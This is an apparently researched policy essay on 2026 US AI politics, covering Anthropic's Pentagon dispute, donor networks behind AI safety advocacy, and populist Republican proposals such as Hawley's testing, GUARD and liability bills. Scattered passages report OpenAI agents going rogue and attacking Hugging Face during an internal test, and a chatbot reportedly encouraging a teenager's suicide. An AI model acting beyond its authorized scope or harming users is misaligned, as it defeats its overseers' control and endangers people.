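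Anthropic's complaint about unchecked power resembles the one conservatives make about AI regulators. The defence secretary used a legitimate security power against Anthropic after it refused his terms, and the company learned of the decision by email the next day. A future defence secretary could use the same power against a contractor whose conditions conservatives support.

As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and the work its contractors do for it.

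## Whether a small donor network controls AI safety advocacy

Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic is also with the philosophy he sees behind the company. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that his department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X in mid-September 2026. Hegseth has accused the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

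Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar or hour. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill began it in 2009 with a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities. Many members later concluded that preventing human extinction would do more good than almost anything else, and that AI was one of the most likely causes of extinction.

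Critics can argue, without alleging bribery, that a few rich donors made a fringe fear look like expert consensus by building the field of AI safety when hardly anyone else cared about it and paying for staff in Congress. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers fear a catastrophe. Donors pay 80 of them to work on policy, and 20 of the other 900 find policy jobs with other funding. Congress then hears from 100 experts, 80 of whom fear a catastrophe, although only 10% of all the researchers do. This can happen without anyone lying or any donor telling people what to say.

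### From Politico's investigation to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about Open Philanthropy. The grantmaker, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created.

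Horizon's fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for three senators who were leading on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers. Others went to the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and two congressional committees. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay fellows' salaries, and TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund fellows.

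Politico also listed what Open Philanthropy had given to organizations that advise Washington or build AI:

| Recipient | Grants | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million and $42 million | 2019 and 2021 |
| OpenAI, then a non-profit | $30 million | 2017 |
| RAND Corporation, for AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million | 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | 2022 |

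The academics who complained to Politico had different worries from today's conservative critics. Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Venkatasubramanian had helped write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The right took over an argument from people who wanted more regulation of bias and misinformation, which many conservatives want government to leave alone.

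Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology and culture, estimated in late 2023 that effective altruists had put half a billion dollars into work on AI's existential risk. By November 2025 her estimate was more than $1 billion, mainly from Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his exchange FTX collapsed. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks cited her work that month when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI.

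In 2026 the critics turned to the money that Anthropic's staff and founders may soon give away. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, described a "pipeline" from effective altruist donors and Anthropic's founders, investors and employees to left-of-centre causes. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* objected to effective altruism itself, arguing that it treats love for one's own family as a defect. After the chief executives' September appeals, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported critics' claim that Moskovitz's network was behind a coordinated campaign.

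### What the totals count

Weiss-Blatt's total is believable. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, count $330 million in Open Philanthropy grants up to 2023. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the effective altruists' online forum, lists Coefficient's giving to AI safety as $400 million for 2025. Together, these figures total $730 million, excluding 2024 and all other donors.

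The larger totals include substantial funding for causes other than AI safety. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014. Much of it went to global health and animal welfare.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $330 million | Open Philanthropy's grants on extreme AI risks | To 2023 |
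| $400 million | Coefficient's giving to AI safety | 2025 |
| Over $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt's total for AI existential risk, all donors | To 2025 |
| $1.25 billion | Giving by six effective altruist grantmakers, apparently to all causes | 2025 |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose's total for money already spent, including Coefficient's grants on every subject | Several years |
| $37.8 billion | Bull Moose's total for pledges | Future |

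About 86% of the "$43 billion machine" is money that nobody has given away yet. Of the $5.9 billion already spent, $3.9 billion is Coefficient's grants, so the total includes money for malaria prevention, which is unrelated to AI regulation.

The Bull Moose Project also counts $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of it to Democrats. Moskovitz gave $135 million of that, or 22%. The report also counts donations from Reid Hoffman and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who had financed Democrats for years before AI safety became a political issue. Bankman-Fried said in 2022 that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, through channels that hid his name. But Moskovitz gave nothing to Republicans, and conservatives can reasonably consider his politics when they judge his grants.

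According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the Bull Moose Project itself shares an address and has financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. These ties don't make the project's arithmetic wrong, but its categories are flawed.

Coefficient's dominance seems to be shrinking as the field grows. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient will give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, with $350 million coming from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic. Coefficient's share of the four funders' total would fall from 82% in 2025 to 59%. The forecast is rough, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient also expects to give $2 billion in total, half of it to global health, so giving the other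 $1 billion to AI safety would leave nothing for its large animal welfare programme.

Estimates of the coming wealth vary even more. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), which shares its title with Compact's essay, estimates that philanthropy will receive well over $100 billion if Anthropic and OpenAI go public above their latest valuations. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at $370 billion. If they gave away 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. That is close to Bull Moose's $37.8 billion, but the Bull Moose figure is a total of pledges, not a yearly amount. Neither figure measures how much would go to AI safety.

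### Funding, coordination, control and falsehood

A bank transfer is enough to prove funding, but proving coordination requires evidence that the recipients agreed on a plan. Proving control requires evidence that the donor could make them do something they would otherwise not have done. Even a controlled organization can be right about AI, so showing that its warnings are false requires evidence about AI.

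Open Philanthropy's funding is undisputed, and it mattered. Campos and Schiff write that it is "difficult to overstate the importance" of this money, which let Open Philanthropy express its own strategic preferences throughout the field. Campos founded an AI safety non-profit himself, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the field. But concern about AI's dangers predates Open Philanthropy's money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in California, turned to those dangers in 2005, and its main early donor was Peter Thiel, later one of Trump's best-known backers in Silicon Valley. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute in 2015. Open Philanthropy started its AI programme only in 2016.

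There is also some evidence of coordination. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND told several members of another donor's network that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked them to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND said he asked this because the draft was not final, and that funders had no influence on its recommendations. Sending drafts to staffers is normal in Washington, but critics can fairly object to the request for secrecy.

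The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* made a similar accusation about the right. It reported that two people from the Center for AI Safety had incorporated Humans First, a campaign aimed at conservatives, without advertising where they worked. If so, the conservatives the campaign approached deserved to know who had founded it. The article also claimed that Humans First is a "censorship vehicle", but that does not follow from who incorporated it.

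People in the network disagreed about licensing, its most important proposal. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended it to Congress in 2023. Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". Three months later, Matheny joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. Campos and Schiff describe long disputes over whether companies such as Anthropic reduce the danger or add to it, and whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did harm by speeding up AI. Some people in the field want to pause development, while others hope to use advanced models for safety research. Weiss-Blatt thinks the movement runs from the top down, but her own map lists hundreds of organizations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks portray it.

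If the donors controlled AI policy, it should look more like what they wanted. In May 2024 Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who had all hosted Horizon fellows, joined the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, in publishing a plan for AI. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for research and did not propose licensing. Young later supported the pause on state AI laws, and Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk. The fellows may have influenced their senators in smaller ways, but this record is evidence against the claim that the network took over Washington.

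Donors have more influence over who gets hired. Horizon told Politico that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation has also indicated that it is not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. Organizations that hope for another grant have reason not to annoy the donor, and an investigator would find no emails showing that they kept quiet for that reason.

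None of this shows whether the warnings are true. Charles Koch, the conservative industrialist, helped found the Cato Institute, but that doesn't refute Cato's criticism of secret AI testing. The fair way to test whether donors manufactured a consensus is to ask researchers the donors don't employ. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The estimate is uncertain, because AI Impacts had taken money from Open Philanthropy and most of the people it contacted did not answer. Still, it is hard to call the fear fringe when the typical respondent shared some of it. The survey does not support the idea that experts agree a catastrophe is likely.

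### Ties to Anthropic and the funders' replies

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico it was "misguided" to think that its funders or grantees acted for money. He said the 2017 grant to OpenAI had supported safety work and bought no equity, and that many grantees working on AI policy did not share the organization's concern about catastrophic risks. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than start-ups, which is true of only some rules. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has since denied that Anthropic's money now directs it, telling Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

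Coefficient and Anthropic are nevertheless close. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives". Some other ties have ended. Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, left Anthropic's board in 2024.

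Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. This addresses the suspicion that he wants regulation so that he can get richer, but a foundation that can give away more when Anthropic's shares rise still has a financial interest in the company.

The conflict matters most when a grantee investigates an AI company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. A damaging report on OpenAI could help Anthropic, and therefore Coefficient, which expects donations from Anthropic's staff. Nothing suggests that this affected the findings. More generally, TNW pointed out that a sharp fall in AI shares would also reduce the money for examining AI companies, perhaps just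 when those companies were taking less care.

Berger's defence is that governments move slowly and that "you don't necessarily want [the laboratories] regulating themselves". He has a point, since somebody had to pay the investigators and money from OpenAI would have been worse. A public fee on large developers, of the kind that could pay for audits, would be a better source of money than either donors or OpenAI.

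Simpler remedies exist for fellows in Congress. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who backed them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight went further and said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. That rule would have kept Horizon's fellows from working on AI bills, and it would apply equally to fellows paid by technology companies.

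Donors also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center, which places reporters in newsrooms, is partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, and NBC disclosed this when it published a fellow's work. The centre's director said in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that neither the centre nor its donors had any say over stories. Crozier (2026) returned to the subject after Amodei's essay, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. In Tarbell's favour, its AI policy newsletter, Transformer, criticized the pro-safety side for hiding its donors in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

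The accusers have interests too. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, said it had sold large parts of its AI holdings. But in July 2025 it invested in Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors, and Vultron's announcement mentioned Sacks's White House job, according to Gizmodo.

### Inquiries in Congress

Congressional Republicans have investigated AI advocacy several times, but only one inquiry targeted a well-known AI safety group. In November 2024 Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) argued that the centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which applies to people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal.

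Cruz showed that the centre was mainly British, had co-hosted a conference with Britain's AI Safety Institute and had lobbied in Washington. He did not show that the British government directed or paid for the lobbying, but the law can also cover people who lobby for a foreign non-profit. The letter doesn't mention Moskovitz or effective altruism. The centre told Reuters it was aware of the request. Cruz became the committee's chairman two months later, but he does not appear to have published any finding against the centre.

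The 2026 inquiries are about China and data centres. E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* reported that leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote in June about foreign influence on opposition to data centres. In July six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate groups with foreign ties, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026). They named Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds socialist organizations, but no effective altruist donor. One of the six, Nathaniel Moran, also sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act that summer, so he evidently thought he could worry about foreign money and still support strict safety rules. On 23 September two House committees asked the tax authorities to examine non-profits allegedly linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to ICNL's *Congressional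 Investigations*.

A finding against Singham's groups would therefore not be evidence about Coefficient. The most prominent Republican inquiry that autumn was Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which Axios reported on 10 September.

### Money on the other side

Opponents of strict rules have more to spend on elections. The political fund Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Its sister organization, Build American AI, launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI, according to reporting collected by Pixel Envy.

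Public First, which supports candidates who favour safety rules, set out to raise at least $50 million, two-fifths of what Leading the Future had raised. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm, Public First Action, which planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties, according to Digital Journal. That gift was 40% of the $50 million target. The criticism that safety advocacy is the project of a few rich people also applies to Leading the Future.

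Leading the Future, the industry's fund, names all the donors to its main committee, while Public First Action can keep its donors secret, as Transformer complained. However, Leading the Future also finances Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

Companies also lobby directly. At their early 2025 rate, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would together spend about $76 million a year on lobbying. That total includes lobbying on other issues, so it is a poor measure of what they spend opposing AI rules. Coefficient's $7 billion is an equally poor measure of what it spends supporting them.

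Safety donors are far ahead in grants. Coefficient's $400 million for 2025 was more than three times what Leading the Future raised, but the two sums fund different things. American charities may not campaign for candidates, and grants like Redwood's pay for engineers who study how to keep AI systems under control. The companies' own research budgets are much larger than Coefficient's. Conservatives are right, though, that the safety side has had far more money for policy research outside the companies, at least since 2019.

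Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety still gets too little funding, and compares it with the $9–15 billion that philanthropists gave to limit climate change in 2023. AI safety is small compared with large causes like this, but the comparison will not persuade a conservative who thinks climate donors already have too much influence.

Neither side can rely on money to win. In 2022 a committee that Bankman-Fried had set up spent $11 million on Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who had worked at an Oxford institute that studied existential risk. Flynn lost the primary. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022).

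### Whether donors explain public concern

Sacks's best evidence that money changed public opinion was that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the same survey, by the polling company Ipsos, found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, where American donors have spent much less. Something that wealthy Western countries have in common would explain the pattern better than Moskovitz's donations.

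The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that donations drove public concern about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in August 2023. It was 50% in 2025, after two more years of growing donations. Adelstein adds that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while effective altruist donors mainly fund research on other dangers.

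Donors may have had more effect on the fear of extinction. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, a question on which few people would have had an opinion in 2015. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, objects that some groups survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. Testing messages is normal in politics, and Build American AI's influencers were doing much the same for the other side. Still, an organization that chooses its warnings by how well they poll gives people a reason to doubt its sincerity.

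The donors' greatest influence on the public was probably indirect. Their grants and the ideas they supported helped shape the people who went on to run AI companies, and a warning from Altman or Amodei gets more attention than an advertisement. By 2026 employees were giving warnings too. In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement asking the White House to slow their companies down, Pirate Wires reported. Many of them may be effective altruists, but they also knew the technology well, and many owned shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

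## The populist right's case for regulating AI companies

Like David Sacks, populists on the right suspect that a few rich people are steering AI policy. Sacks opposes regulation because he suspects AI safety donors, while the populists demand it because they are most suspicious of the people who run the AI companies.

The two camps clashed in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual gathering of nationalist conservatives in Washington. On the first day Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, called AI developers traitors to the nation and apostates. Later that day Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, praised technology founders as heroes in a speech. Miller took the microphone and told him that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism", according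 to the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025).

On 4 September, Josh Hawley told the same conference that AI threatened "the common man's liberty". That day, Trump hosted about two dozen technology leaders at a White House dinner, where he sat next to Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman thanked him for being so "pro-business, pro-innovation". Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a populist think tank, described both events in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. He noted that a conservative can denounce a company's business model or ideology without denouncing the technology. This distinction matters for policy because Congress can regulate a business model but can't outlaw an ideology, and few of the conference speakers wanted to ban AI altogether.

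### Corporate power

In his speech, Hawley described twenty years of innovation as a transfer of power "from us to them". He said technology companies record what people click and buy, and decide who may speak. He expected AI to give more power to the people who already had the most. In 2026 he told an American Compass gala that AI, left to itself, would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen". He said Republicans had to choose between being the party of the boardroom and the party of the "covenant", his term for the country's moral commitments to workers, families and the poor.

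Steve Bannon has made the same case more bluntly. Transformer reported that when the Senate was considering a pause on state AI laws in 2025, he and others complained to Marsha Blackburn's office about a compromise she had negotiated. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that nobody could let "these tech bros" go a decade without regulations. In his closing remarks at the conference, he questioned whether people in Silicon Valley were loyal to the United States and said he didn't want them making decisions for Americans.

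Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said freedom "can also be undermined by these massive companies", according to the Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*. A libertarian would answer that a company can't jail anyone and that customers who dislike one chatbot can switch to another. Several companies compete to sell chatbots, so this is a good answer to concerns about prices and political slant, but it does little for a truck driver who loses his job to software he never bought.

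### Jobs and wages

Hawley told the conference that driverless vehicles would put America's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", and that fast-food, bank and customer-service jobs would go too. He also cited an unnamed chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, which Dario Amodei had also said a few months earlier. Populists therefore get some of their most alarming evidence from AI executives, whom they distrust, though it is reasonable to believe an executive who admits that his product may hurt people.

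"Near instantly" is an exaggeration, because trucks last for years and companies would need time and money to replace them. A Yale study published in October 2025 found no discernible evidence that AI was disrupting the labour market, but it is more than a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since. Employers can also shrink their staff by not replacing people who leave, which shows up more slowly than layoffs.

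For Hawley, work is about more than income. He said that a man without work can't support a wife and children or be independent, and so isn't free. Even generous government payments would not solve that problem. Retraining might, and Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed paying for it with a tax on AI companies' profits. Hawley wants to keep the jobs themselves. He said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents, and that companies should have to report each time they replace a worker with a machine.

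Reserving jobs for humans would be expensive and would harm some people outside the industry. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless vehicles could prevent a tenth of those deaths, banning them would result in 4,000 preventable deaths a year. This is the strongest form of the libertarian argument about unseen benefits. Requiring companies to report the workers they replace would have far smaller drawbacks and would provide evidence about whether Hawley's predictions are coming true.

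Hawley has taken the argument to organized labour. In June 2026 he told the convention of the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). Pro-growth conservatives struggle to see this as conservative. The newsletter Faster, Please! called his conference speech "thoroughly Down Wing", its term for hostility to progress.

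### Children and families

The populists' best evidence concerns chatbots and children, because families have already come forward. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI, told Congress in September 2025 that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam to take his own life and offered to write his suicide note. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and former school counsellor, told Transformer that "we don't beta-test on our kids".

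Hawley opened a Senate investigation of Meta in August 2025, after reports that its internal rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. According to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2025), he then wrote to other companies, saying that more than 70% of American children were using AI chatbots and that parental controls often didn't work or didn't exist.

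His main proposal is the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee passed unanimously on 30 April 2026. The bill would:

- impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others;
- ban AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, for minors;
- make chatbots disclose that they are not human and not licensed professionals.

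Sen. Josh Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote. The bill had 19 cosponsors from both parties but was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late June.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation, objected that the bill would effectively keep children off chatbots. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) also criticises the bill's effects on free speech, its age checks and its exclusion of parents. A company can't keep minors out without checking everyone's age, so adults would lose some anonymity. The exclusion of parents should trouble conservatives in particular, since they usually want parents to make such decisions. Hawley answers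 that the law doesn't leave decisions about drinking or driving to parents either.

Most of the populist right's case has little to do with frontier models. A companion chatbot can hurt a lonely teenager even if it is far from capable of attacking a power grid, so rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power would not cover many of the products that worry parents.

### Human dignity and religion

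Hawley began his conference speech with Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth but loses it to a snake. He compared Gilgamesh with Silicon Valley's transhumanists, who want technology to free people from limits such as ageing and death. He traced their beliefs to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few" to be the important words, and argued that trying to overcome ordinary human weakness ends in contempt for most people.

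This part of Hawley's speech is a weak account of anyone's motives. He named no AI executive who despises farmers or construction workers, and a polio vaccine also overcomes a human weakness without implying contempt for people. But his concern about dignity doesn't depend on motives. If machines did nearly all the useful work, most people could be left with nothing that others need from them.

Joe Allen, who works with Steve Bannon on the *War Room* podcast, told Transformer that AI was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" because its makers mean to create something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God". Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, described a related belief among evangelicals that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them.

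Christians don't all support the same AI policy, however. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, only to see it "accelerating responsibly". One of them, the pastor Jeff Grenell, lets his theology students use AI to outline a sermon but not to write it.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley's conference speech also called for government to inspect all frontier systems. On 29 September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate to do this. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold Biden's order used. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme that includes attacks by expert red teams and, where feasible, independent assessments. Some of the testing would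 be classified.

The bill would require each developer of a covered system to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release the system or sell access to it, and would have to pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. For Anthropic, which has $65 billion in annual revenue, a year of the minimum penalty would equal about 0.6% of revenue. The bill sets no maximum and specifies no other penalty.

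The programme would require developers to submit their systems for testing and would give them a report on the results. The bill doesn't say that a system must pass, so this requirement isn't a licence in the usual sense. But the bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't say whether a developer may release a system during testing, so a slow or hostile official could hold a model back.

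Three details affect objections that other conservatives have raised:

- **Size.** The bill has no revenue threshold, and it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the computing threshold. A start-up that adapts a very large open model could face the same duties as Google, so the complaint about protecting big companies applies better here than to the state laws.
- **Internal use.** The bill defines deployment as giving access to outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside the company, so a ban on deployment would not by itself have prevented the attack. The testing duty could have helped, because it covers developers that have begun a training run.
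- **Scope.** The tests would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weaponization by an enemy, deception by AI systems and damage to "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Loss of control includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". An ordinary software bug could fit that description.

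Within 360 days, the Energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements. The secretary would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, defined roughly as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape human control. The options could include "potential nationalization".

The bill went to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote and argued that industry-led evaluations were "not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the election. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

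### Hawley's inquiry and the liability bills

On 8 September 2026 Hawley told Altman that the Senate subcommittee he chairs, which oversees disaster management, was investigating the Hugging Face attack. His letter said the inquiry would also cover "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", CyberScoop reported. He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that the company had redacted important details from its report, and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions, Axios reported. He cited as evidence of existential risk three Anthropic researchers who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

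Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day after Trump's White House accord. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. Three of the five witnesses worked for organizations that study severe AI risks: METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, recommended mandatory embedded evaluators, also the first step of Amodei's plan. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel talked about keeping up with China. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reports and information sharing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

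Hawley's preferred remedy was liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had earlier described the bill as holding developers responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. A year earlier, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had proposed the broader AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over them as they can over a defective car (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

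The standard of fault would decide many cases. Suppose a company takes every precaution a careful developer would, and its agents still escape and shut down a hospital's computers. The company would probably win under the recklessness standard Hawley announced for hacking, and under the part of the AI LEAD Act that penalizes a failure to take reasonable care. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who testified at the hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which the company would have to pay however careful it had been.

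These bills come closer to libertarian principles than the testing bill, because a lawsuit usually follows an injury. Libertarians still dislike them. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and the testing bill would set back American AI and the economy. But a libertarian who says existing law can deal with AI's harms has to accept that some companies will lose in court.

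### Amy Kremer and the alliance with safety advocates

Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, is a former leader of the Tea Party, the conservative movement against taxes and federal spending that began in 2009. She also helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. She said of the technology leaders around Trump, "All they care about is power and control and money." In June 2026 her group was planning rallies against data centres in five states in "the spirit of the Tea Party", according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). Although the Tea Party wanted less government and Kremer now wants more, she would say that both causes set ordinary people against an arrogant elite.

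Kremer's allies include progressive advocates of AI safety, such as the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. Critics have dismissed her group as a front because it reportedly originated with staff of the Center for AI Safety. That charge is less serious because her supporters have their own grievances. Hawley and Bannon had already been attacking technology companies for years.

Populists and safety advocates generally agree that outsiders should test frontier models, developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, and states should remain free to pass their own laws. Neither group trusts AI companies to supervise themselves. Otherwise, they often have only their opposition to the industry in common.

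If the Energy Department tested a new model thoroughly and found that people could control it completely, many safety advocates would be content to see it released. Hawley would still object if it put truckers out of work, and Allen would still think building it was blasphemous. Hawley would also worry a great deal about a companion chatbot too weak to threaten civilization, which would matter much less to a researcher who studies human extinction.

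Miller belongs to both groups, and his conference talk shows how he tries to unite them. He thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, but finds many people strangely unconcerned when he says so. He therefore spent most of the talk arguing that even if humanity survived, such AI would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. Someone persuaded by those arguments might support a halt to development without believing that AI would cause human extinction.

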